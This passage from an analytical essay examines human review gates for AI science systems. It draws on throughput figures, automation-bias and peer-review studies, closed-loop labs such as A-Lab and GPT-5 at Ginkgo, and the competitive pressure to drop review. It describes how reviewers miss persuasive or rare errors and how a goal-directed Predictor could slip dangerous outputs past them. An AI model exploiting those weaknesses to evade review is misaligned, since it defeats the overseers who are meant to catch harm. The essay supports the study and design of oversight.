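| Di Gianluca and colleagues, materials | about 100,000 in each database | 34 | fewer than 17 |

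Success means something different in each row. An antibiotic had to act against bacteria, a protein had to attach to its target, and a material had to form as intended. Most of the compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make came out as disordered variants or mixtures instead of the predicted structure. This shows that a database listing is weak evidence that a laboratory can make the compound, though another method might have produced some of the predicted structures.

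In every row, software or a small team discarded nearly all the candidates before anyone tested them. The MIT team didn't need chemists to read 36 million designs, but it can't know how many good antibiotics the screening rejected.

A more accurate predictor can reduce the need for testing. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports that 29 designed proteins, 82.9% of those tested, attached to PD-L1, a target for cancer drugs. At that rate a team needs about 1.2 tests for each success, compared with about ten for GM2A. The targets probably explain part of the difference, since GM2A had no previously reported designed binder and an earlier set of 30 designs produced none. ProteoCraft's success rate was lower for a second target, at four out of nine.

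Automated laboratories can test more candidates, but people still have to check the results. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the corrected figures for A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory that made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 82 years to attempt 100,000 compounds. The published correction classed four compounds as inconclusive because the X-ray measurements did not clearly identify what the robots had made. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends taking independent measurements by other methods and counting attempted, reported and confirmed materials separately.

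### Understanding, judging safety and testing

These figures measure different kinds of work by different people. With a newly designed antibiotic, for example, a medicinal chemist can judge whether the structure and the reasoning behind it make sense. Deciding whether it would be safe to make might require a toxicologist or a biosafety committee, and a laboratory team then has to make and test it on bacteria.

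STOC's numbers are about understanding, and the materials figures are about physical testing. Neither includes the time people spend judging safety, the task that matters most to the argument for a review gate. A safety reviewer may also need to know things the scientist doesn't, such as how somebody could misuse a result, so adding chemists would not necessarily shorten the wait for a safety decision.

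A review gate requires a check before anyone acts, but in a laboratory science the only conclusive check of a prediction is an experiment, which is itself an action. Codreanu told Gamble that checking a mathematical result means reading a proof or code, while in physical fields the check is the experiment. Before the experiment, a reviewer therefore can't establish that a new compound works, and can at most judge whether the prediction is credible and whether the test is safe and worth its cost.

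A shortage of laboratory time is not in itself a reason to remove the reviewer. A-Lab attempted about 3.4 targets a day, while the review team in the earlier example could check 20 outputs a day. If such a team approved each target in advance, the robots would still be the bottleneck.

However, approving even one output can be hard. Vivek Natarajan, who works on Google DeepMind's research agent Co-Scientist, says that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output, and Google DeepMind adds that finding it can require deep expertise.

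### How often people catch a machine's mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer against one's own evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it on 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

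When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of cases correctly. When it was wrong, the share fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among the very experienced. The very experienced group therefore did more than twice as well as the inexperienced one, but still rated more than half of these cases incorrectly. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would have seen almost no difference between the groups.

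The experiment was small and included only five very experienced radiologists, and a wrong rating is not always a missed cancer. Wrong suggestions were also far more common in it than the 1 in 100 used in many safety examples. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) combined several experiments in *Automation bias: a systematic review* and found a more modest effect, with wrong advice from a decision-support system increasing the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

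People can also ignore a machine's warning when they should act on it. Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous doses or drug combinations, but doctors can override the warnings. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found override rates between 49% and 96%.

Doctors are often right to override medication alerts, because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors overrode about 53% of alerts, and that about 53% of the overrides assessed were appropriate. But a doctor who gets used to dismissing useless alerts may also dismiss a useful one.

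The 2025 design for Scientist AI could produce the same problem, since its Guardrail refers ambiguous or risky queries to people. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 outputs are dangerous and the Guardrail flags 90 of them, along with 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would receive 585 flagged outputs, about 15% of them dangerous. A reviewer who approved them all would be right about 85% of the time but would let through all 90 dangerous outputs.

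### Experts reading scientific work

A study of peer review gives some idea of how well experts find errors by reading. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent papers containing nine deliberately added major errors to 607 reviewers for a medical journal. On the first paper, the reviewers reported an average of 2.6 of the nine, or 29%. Training made little difference.

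A reviewer can reject a paper after finding one serious error and not list the rest, so missing 71% of the errors doesn't mean passing 71% of bad papers. If each error had an independent 29% chance of discovery, a reviewer would find at least one of the nine about 95% of the time. But a scientific AI's output might contain only one serious error, and then 29% is the more relevant figure.

Experts can also overrate AI-generated ideas when they have only read them. In an earlier experiment, specialists in language technology rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources, each spending over 100 hours. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores for AI ideas fell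 significantly more than those for human ideas, which closed the gap between them. The sample was small and the AI models are now old, but the study measured separately how good the ideas looked on paper and how well they worked.

In a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), 6,749 scientists judged the novelty, feasibility and likely truth of hypotheses related to their own papers. Some were rephrased versions of their own hypotheses, and others came from AI. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, so an operator can't assume that an automated judge will make the same decisions as the experts it replaces, though the result doesn't establish which side was right.

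Experienced programmers seem stricter. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on software they knew well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its code. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The mistaken belief still matters, because an operator who relied on reviewers' impressions could badly misjudge how much time review takes.

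### Volume, time pressure and trust

Catch rates tend to fall under the conditions a busy review team would face. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. If that decline compounded, four more reminders would cut acceptance to about a quarter of its original level. The study was observational, so patients with many reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having more urgent problems.

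Time pressure has a similar effect. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues, 2015), five radiologists read some scans at their normal speed and others twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed.

The earlier model of review time predicts that a reviewer who misses 10% at normal speed would miss about 32% in half the time. The radiologists missed 27%, which is close. With so few cases, the match could be partly luck, but it suggests that the model is reasonable.

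Rare errors are also harder to catch than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. If a Predictor made fewer mistakes, reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of them. A test in which half the outputs contained planted errors would make reviewers look better than they are.

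As trust grows, people may also lose some of the skill that made them useful as reviewers. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Patients or working conditions could also have changed, so the study can't prove that AI caused the decline. If it did, a reviewer who used a scientific AI every day might become worse at noticing its errors.

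### When review improves results

Other studies find clear benefits from review. In *Manuscript Quality before and after Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine* (Goodman, Berlin and colleagues, 1994), experts scored 111 papers before and after review and editing, and average scores improved on 33 of 34 measures of quality. The study covered only papers that the journal accepted, so it doesn't show whether review keeps bad work out.

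Doctors and AI can work well together despite automation bias. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for radiologists using the standard method. The AI also reduced the number of mammogram readings by 44%. However, both groups had human readers, so the trial doesn't measure how much the radiologists added to the AI.

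*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments across many tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone. Combining them helped most when people were better than the AI at the task, presumably because they could tell when to overrule it.

Human review is more valuable where scientists have more knowledge than the system. A case from Google DeepMind shows how it can be less useful where they have less. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, used decades of experience to choose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and DeepMind's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. A reviewer with the same views as Peltz might have rejected those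 two. Five drugs are far too few for a general conclusion, and the account comes from the company that built the system.

A reviewer can prevent harm without being better than the Predictor at predicting liver drugs. Someone who knows that a compound is explosive can stop a dangerous experiment even if they have no idea whether it would cure a disease.

### Combining the Predictor's failures with the reviewers' misses

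Suppose 1 in 100 of the Predictor's outputs is dangerous. The share that reaches the world is

dangerous outputs released = dangerous share × (1 − catch rate).

If 1 in 100 outputs is dangerous, reviewers who catch 90% of the dangerous ones let through one per 1,000 outputs reviewed, and reviewers who catch half let through one per 200. For a team that handles 20 outputs a day, that means one dangerous release every 50 days at the higher catch rate and one every ten days at the lower.

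The experiments suggest that a catch rate of 0.9 would be hard to maintain. If reviewers missed 30% of dangerous outputs, as Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of rare tools, they would let through 3 dangerous ones for every 1,000 outputs reviewed. If they caught only a fifth, as the inexperienced radiologists did, they would let through 8. None of these studies involved dangerous scientific outputs, so the figures give a range of possibilities rather than a forecast.

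If the team doubles its pace to 40 outputs a day, the model of review time predicts that its miss rate will rise from 10% to 32%. Twice as many dangerous outputs would arrive and reviewers would miss about three times as large a share of them, so dangerous releases would increase more than sixfold.

The formula is correct only if it uses the reviewers' catch rate for the dangerous outputs the Predictor produces. Operators are more likely to measure the rate on planted errors or ordinary mistakes. Using that figure assumes that what reviewers miss doesn't depend on how the Predictor fails, which is false when its errors are persuasive.

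In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 outputs, 80 contain an obvious danger and 20 a persuasive one. Reviewers catch 99% of the obvious dangers but only 54% of the persuasive ones. Overall, they catch 90% of the dangerous outputs and miss about ten, nine of them persuasive. If a better Predictor eliminates three quarters of the obvious dangers and none of the persuasive ones, the number of dangerous outputs falls from 100 to 40, but the number released falls only from about 10 to 9.4. The catch rate drops to about 77%, although the reviewers are just as careful as before.

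Even if the Predictor has no hidden goal, reviewers may miss its errors because they rely on the same theory. Prein and colleagues note that the standard calculations for new materials are accurate near absolute zero but often favour structures that no laboratory can make. A chemist who checked a prediction by repeating the calculation would get the same wrong answer and probably become more confident in it.

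A Predictor with goals would pose a more serious risk. If it made 1 in 10 outputs dangerous and reviewers caught only a tenth of those, 9 in 100 outputs would be dangerous and pass review. That is 90 times the original estimate of 1 in 1,000, which assumed that dangerous outputs would be rare and easy to catch.

A company could accidentally select for persuasive errors if it trained several Predictors and kept the one whose answers reviewers approved most often. Reviewers approve convincing mistakes as well as accurate answers, and the company couldn't distinguish the two from approval figures. Consequence-invariance forbids this selection because approval is an effect of released answers. The company could still use approval records to study its reviewers, as long as it never used them to train or choose a Predictor.

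## What science gains when a system chooses its own experiments

The main scientific argument for a closed loop is that each result can change which experiment is worth doing next. If a person has to approve every experiment, the system waits for a reviewer each time the plan changes. How much this slows the research depends on how often the plan changes, how long an experiment takes and how many experiments the laboratory can run at once.

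### How much an experiment would teach

If 1,024 theories are equally likely, there are ten bits of uncertainty about which is correct. An experiment with two possible results has an information gain, or expected reduction in uncertainty, of at most one bit, so finding the correct theory takes at least ten such experiments on average.

The measure leaves out time and expense, so *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*, a yeast study, treats the goal as maximising information gain while keeping both down. The software in *AIMBio-Mat* (2026), a design for a materials research platform, recommends the highest-scoring experiment among those that pass governance and safety rules. An expert can accept the recommendation, override it or ask for more evidence.

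Information gain also accounts only for the theories under consideration. Suppose a gene controls an enzyme indirectly, but the system compares only two theories, that the gene makes the enzyme and that it has no connection to it. An experiment could raise the first theory's probability to 99% and score well, even though that theory is wrong. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) proposes a signal that halts the loop and calls a person when none of the available theories is adequate.

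### Training the experiment generator

The network that estimates information gain learns from synthetic cases, each combining an experiment, a theory and a possible result. For each case, Bengio and colleagues would have the system calculate

score = log₂ [P(result given the theory) / P(result averaged over all theories)].

The first section described two equally likely theories, one giving a positive result a 90% probability and the other 10%. Averaged over both, the probability of a positive result is 50%. If the system draws the first theory and a positive result, the score is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. A negative result scores log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. Weighted by their probabilities under that theory, the two scores average 0.53 bits, which is the experiment's information gain. A network that learns to predict the average score therefore learns the gain without listing every theory.

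The experiment generator then learns from this estimator. Bengio and colleagues propose a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce high-scoring candidates more often than low-scoring ones. In the simplest version, an experiment that scored 0.6 would come up twice as often as one that scored 0.3. The resulting variety helps a laboratory that runs many experiments at once, because running the best experiment 31 times would produce mostly redundant results.

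This training uses only simulated results, so the generator can learn without a laboratory. However, it depends on the Predictor's theories. If the Predictor is confidently wrong about a question, every experiment on that question will seem to offer little, and the generator will seldom propose one. The 2025 paper describes the design but does not test it.

### Finding a dose threshold

Suppose a drug has no effect below a certain dose and works above it. Researchers have divided the possible range into 1,024 intervals, and the threshold is equally likely to be in any of them. A test at the boundary between two intervals shows whether the threshold is higher or lower. The most informative test is in the middle, because it halves the possibilities. Repeating this finds the right interval in ten tests, but the choice of each next test depends on the previous result, so the reviewer has to approve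 all ten separately.

If the laboratory runs 31 evenly spaced tests per round, the first round narrows the range to 32 intervals and the second narrows it to one, for a total of 62 tests and two approvals. Testing all 1,023 boundaries at once takes one approval.

The table assumes that each approval takes two days and that the laboratory can run any number of tests side by side in one day.

| Rounds | Tests | Days waiting for approval | Total days | Total days without approval |
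|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 29 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 62 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Batching the tests into two rounds instead of ten cuts the wait for approval from 20 days to 4. Even with review, this schedule finishes four days before an unreviewed system that runs one test at a time.

Using fewer rounds requires more tests. Going from ten rounds to three is a good tradeoff, since it saves 21 days and takes 19 more tests. Going from three rounds to two saves three days and takes 33 more tests, which makes sense if saving a day is worth more than 11 tests. Going from two rounds to one also saves three days but takes 961 more tests, so a day would have to be worth about 320 tests.

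These savings require a laboratory that can run tests side by side. With a single instrument and one-day tests, ten rounds of one test take 30 days including approvals, and two rounds of 31 tests take 66. With one instrument, the two-round schedule is faster only if each test takes less than about 7.4 hours. The reviewer must also be able to approve 31 tests about as quickly as one, which is plausible for 31 doses of the same drug but less so for 31 unrelated compounds.

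Batching is harder when an experiment has many variables. Ten ingredients at ten levels each make 10 billion possible mixtures, far too many to test at once, so later rounds have to build on earlier ones. Batching also helps little when tests are very fast. If each test were a one-second simulation, an unreviewed loop would find the threshold in ten seconds, while even a single approval would take two days.

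### Whether choosing data makes a system better at prediction

A system that chooses its own data might also become a better predictor. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that the skills a system uses to choose actions also help it choose what to learn from, so an agent will understand the world better than a pure predictor does. Branwen also makes the economic argument that human overseers slow a system down.

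Most data teach a model very little, because it already predicts them well. Records of human experts' work also have large gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so leave no data about what happens after them. A model that can choose its next observation can fill those gaps. The essay cites a theoretical result that, on a simple problem, choosing examples reduces the number needed from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. Finding the dose threshold is a problem of this kind. With ε at 1/1,024, choosing the tests reduces their number from about a thousand to ten.

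Branwen also argues more generally that an agent can do anything a pure predictor does, because it can always decline to act, and that it should do better whenever acting helps. Branwen adds that this requires enough data for the agent to learn when acting is useless and enough time for it to benefit from exploration, and that training an agent can take much more computing power.

The essay's best-known example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves in a fixed collection of human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. But a computer can apply the rules of Go perfectly, so AlphaGo could generate reliable new data without physical experiments. Much of the essay's other evidence also concerns choices inside a computer, such as which part of an image to process or which stored examples to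 train on. This evidence supports access to exact simulators more strongly than access to laboratories.

Protein structure prediction, which Bengio and colleagues cite as the best-known case of scientific progress without agency, shows that a fixed dataset can be enough. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned largely from a public archive of structures that scientists had already measured, and it ordered no experiments. But those scientists had spent decades carefully choosing which proteins to measure, and few other fields have a comparable archive.

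Branwen's argument also doesn't establish that the system must run its experiments without approval. The system learns the same thing from an experiment whether a robot starts it immediately or two days later, after a chemist approves it. Review reduces what the system learns only if the delay leaves time for fewer experiments or the reviewer rejects informative ones.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) gives a more direct measure of the benefit of choosing experiments. In a simulation that replayed stored measurements from a chemistry instrument, an AI agent looked for the best oxidant for making a dye by choosing which samples to inject. It measured the best one at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. Choosing therefore roughly halved the number of injections, whereas it cut the work a hundredfold in the dose example. The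 gain is unusually large when searching for a threshold because a single result can rule out half of the remaining possibilities.

In the physical part of the study, people set limits for the whole campaign and the agent submitted measurements within them. Software had to authorise and validate any operation that changed the state of the equipment. Chemists later confirmed the agent's interpretations of the results.

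### The first closed-loop laboratories

Closed loops are older than large language models. A robot called Adam, which went into service at the end of 2005, investigated yeast enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. Its software found candidate genes by comparing yeast with other organisms. Adam then tested each candidate by growing yeast strains that lacked the gene, with and without particular nutrients. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes Adam's rule for selecting experiments, which minimised the total cost of identifying the genes.

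*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12. Manual experiments verified three of those conclusions, and published evidence supported six more. One conclusion was probably wrong. The growth results fitted the hypothesis that a certain gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase, but the gene turned out to be involved in regulating metabolism, which could produce the same results. Adam's model of yeast did not include that kind of regulation, so the software could not consider this alternative.

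No one approved Adam's individual experiments, and people only had to supply yeast strains and materials. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, but each typically ran for four days, so the speed of the work depended on how fast the yeast grew.

Some physical experiments are much faster. *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning* describes a system from 2020 that chose its own measurements at a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays. The work led to a new material for computer memory. Each cycle took seconds to minutes, and in one version a person contributed within each cycle. If a cycle took one minute and a reviewer needed five more to approve it, the experiment would take six times as long.

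### A-Lab and its disputed materials

A-Lab, the robotic materials laboratory at Berkeley, had a more complicated loop. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) explain that one model generated up to five recipes for each target by analogy with published ones, and another proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the product with X-rays. If the target made up half the product or less, an active-learning program used earlier results to propose a different recipe.

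Of the 36 compounds in the corrected results, A-Lab made 30 with recipes that models had derived from a fixed dataset of scientific literature. Active learning improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the literature-based recipes had failed to produce at all. Those six are the clearest benefit of letting results determine the next experiment. The program also recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances, which let it skip recipes whose outcome it could already infer. This cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%.

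Researchers set the criteria for the targets but didn't have to approve each recipe. A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or nearly 21 a day. The review team in the earlier examples, which checks 20 outputs a day, would have fallen slightly behind if it had examined every one. Without that review, the pace depended on the furnaces and other equipment.

The original paper reported 41 new materials, or 43 with some human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. They judged that about two thirds were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, whereas the predictions had assumed that each element has its own positions. They also found that the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable and that known compounds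 or mixtures often explained the measurements better than the claimed material.

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. After reanalysing the measurements by hand, they stood by all the reported successes except the four inconclusive ones. They also removed another compound because the training data had mistakenly included it. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so some of the disagreement is about definitions. The rest is about whether X-ray measurements alone can identify these compounds.

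The dispute matters for closed loops because A-Lab used the same automated analysis to decide what to do next. If the analysis wrongly showed that a compound had been made, A-Lab would stop looking for a better recipe. Szymanski and colleagues consider the analysis generally reliable at identifying the main product, which guides the search. Checking the results took much longer than the 17 days of robotic work, since the critics submitted their paper two months after the original appeared.

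A-Lab has since become faster. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. An AI agent proposes each round, but people still set the direction and decide what to test next. When a rack jams at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who may be able to fix it remotely.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

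One of the largest recent trials connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed plates that each tested 78 mixtures four times. Robots combined the ingredients and measured how much fluorescent protein each mixture produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

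In six rounds over six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates designed by GPT-5, containing 29,527 different mixtures. The cost of the protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, and the yield per litre rose by 27%.

The schedule resembled the large batches in the dose example, because with six rounds, results from one round could shape the next only five times. A two-day approval before each round would have added 12 days to the six months, or about 7%. The reactions usually took 20 hours, while a round took a month on average. Running dozens of plates, preparing reagents and improving the process probably took up most of that month.

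The procedure did not require a scientist to approve each mixture. A program checked that every design used available reagents, permitted volumes and a valid layout, and Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots. Two seriously flawed plates still got through. One exceeded the intended volume. In the other, a unit-conversion error left only glucose and ribose in each well, so the plate produced no protein. The program mainly tested whether the laboratory could run an experiment, so it could pass one that was pointless.

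It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. By then the team had also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the new record came three rounds and two months after GPT-5 received the tools and papers. It compares the result with the published record, not with what a person or a simpler program could achieve by choosing mixtures for the same robots.

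People also did some of the decisive testing. The $422 figure applies to one protein and comes from follow-up tests in small tubes, which Smith and colleagues describe as manual. When the team used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, it detected nine of them.

### Loops that keep more human approval

Google has built a prototype that keeps people more closely involved. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes AI agents that design molecules, test them with a liquid-handling robot and revise their designs. Before the robot moves, software checks a digital model of the workbench for problems such as collisions and mismatched containers. Researchers still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot. In one search, the system identified a molecule that seemed better than earlier ones, but added controls showed that the molecule did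 not recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents designing aptamers, short strands of DNA that attach to particular targets. When the team tested designs against several targets, many attached to the wrong ones. The agents traced this to certain sequence patterns and switched to different structures, which restored selectivity. A single large batch could not have produced either correction, because the design had to change after an unexpected result. A human check between rounds would probably have delayed these corrections but not prevented them.

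Ross King, who led the work on Adam, and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology have added language models and automated reasoning to a later robot, Eve. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the system identifies questions about yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. King says people remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance and overseeing the ethics. None of these tasks requires someone to approve each experiment.

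Approving each cycle would become impractical at the scale some researchers are planning. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes Genesis, a system intended to control 1,000 tiny bioreactors and complete 1,000 cycles a day. Approving every cycle would take 50 review teams of the size in the earlier examples. Genesis has not been shown to reach that rate, but if it did, approval would be a much larger obstacle than it would have been in Ginkgo's laboratory.

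### Why biomedical loops differ from mathematics

The table shows how a two-day approval before every cycle would affect four of these laboratories. The synchrotron figure assumes a five-minute cycle, and the A-Lab figure counts only the time samples spent at full temperature.

| Loop | Time per cycle | Time per cycle with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Synchrotron measurements | 5 minutes | 577 times as long |
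| A-Lab | at least 4 hours | up to 13 times as long |
| Adam | 4 days | 1.5 times as long |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | about 30 days | 1.07 times as long |

Waiting for approval would slow mathematics and programming even more than synchrotron work. If a computer took ten seconds to check a candidate proof, it could check 1,000 in under three hours. With a two-day approval before each attempt, the same search would take about five and a half years. Letting the search run and having people read the final proof would be more sensible.

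Zitnik notes that programs have improved results on mathematical problems open for decades by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates. This approach transfers poorly to biomedicine, where an AI system has to plan over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results. Zitnik also says the evidence for complete loops, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

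Noise greatly increases the number of tests needed. If each test in the dose example gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, it would yield at most 0.53 bits instead of one, and finding the threshold reliably would take about 19 tests. At a 30% error rate, it would take about 84. If a reviewer approved those 84 tests one at a time, the approvals would take 168 days. But if each test took a month, the experiments would take seven years, and removing the reviewer would shorten the project by only about 6%.

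## Commercial and government pressure to remove the reviewer

In the last example, approvals added 168 days to a seven-year project. A laboratory delayed that long could lose a patent or the credit for a discovery to a rival that skipped the approvals. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues on economic grounds that such competition will keep pushing users from systems that advise towards systems that act.

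### Why a rival's speed matters

In high-frequency trading, Branwen's main example, programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, so a firm that waits for a human overseer soon falls behind. Laboratories could face the same problem. Suppose two laboratories each need ten days of work for a research cycle, and one adds ten days of review. The laboratory without review completes two cycles for each one its rival does. If better software and robots cut the work to one day at both laboratories, but review still takes ten, it completes 11 cycles for each one its rival does.

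Branwen adds that an operator may then replace the human with an AI that is worse in many respects, as long as it is much faster. An unreviewed laboratory will waste some cycles on mistakes that a reviewer would have caught. In the example, it would keep its lead until it wasted half its cycles at the original speed, or 10 of every 11 once the work took a day. These fractions leave out any harm to other people.

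Reviewers also look more expensive as the system improves. Suppose a team checks 20 outputs a day at $500 each, 1 output in 1,000 is dangerous, and the team catches 70% of the dangerous ones. It would stop a dangerous output about once every 71 days, at a cost of about $714,000 per catch. If the Predictor became ten times safer, the team would go nearly two years between catches, and each would cost about $7.1 million. Review would still be worth the money if each catch prevented $10 million of harm, but in about seven quarters out of eight, a manager would see $900,000 of spending and no catches.

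Rivalry can make companies skip a review that they would all prefer to keep. Suppose two companies are racing for a patent worth $100 million. Each has an even chance of winning if both review or neither does, but a company that skips review alone wins 80% of the time. Skipping also creates a 1% chance of an accident that costs $500 million, of which the company pays a tenth. If its rival reviews, a company expects to gain $79.5 million by skipping and $50 million by reviewing. If its rival skips, it expects $49.5 million by skipping and $20 million by reviewing. Each company therefore does better by skipping whatever its rival does, but when both skip, each expects $0.5 million less than if both had reviewed.

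| | Rival reviews | Rival skips review |
|---|---|---|
| Company reviews | $50 million | $20 million |
| Company skips review | $79.5 million | $49.5 million |

Skipping review is worth $29.5 million more to each company than reviewing, whatever its rival does. If both skip, each is slightly worse off than if both had reviewed, and other people bear an expected $9 million in accident costs. Making the companies pay for the whole accident wouldn't change their choice, because the expected cost would rise only to $5 million each. A rule requiring both to review would work better, since neither would fall behind. The public benefits from an earlier discovery, but that benefit may be far smaller than the patent's value to the winner if the loser would have made the discovery a few weeks later.

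The argument is strongest in cases like "advanced chess", another of Branwen's examples, in which people and programs play as a team. A player who adds nothing finds out within hours, and a lost game injures nobody. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by picking among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, even misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided the games.

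Trading is similar, except that mistakes can be ruinous. Branwen cites Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012 because of faulty software. Branwen argues that a trading firm could not stay profitable with many humans involved in its decisions, so people struggle to intervene when something breaks. Trading firms did not bring back human approval of individual trades after the loss.

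Aviation fits Branwen's argument less well. Branwen points out that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and doubts that pilots make flying safer overall. Yet airliners still carry pilots because regulators require every airline to have them. Branwen accepts that law and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

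### Whether advisory tools stay advisory

Holden Karnofsky was more optimistic about "tool AI", which produces plans and leaves the user to act on them, as Google Maps does with routes. In the 2012 text reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software. Programmers could therefore leave out the instructions to execute, and Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work this way by default.

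Karnofsky also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone who did this without being very sure of the system would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and should be stopped with security measures. This answer suits a single reckless release better than a long series of small relaxations, each with a reasonable justification. Karnofsky's own proposal allowed for such a series, because operators could give a tool more autonomy to collect data by dropping particular steps of human review once those steps were clearly working as intended. An operator in a hurry could follow the same procedure on weaker evidence.

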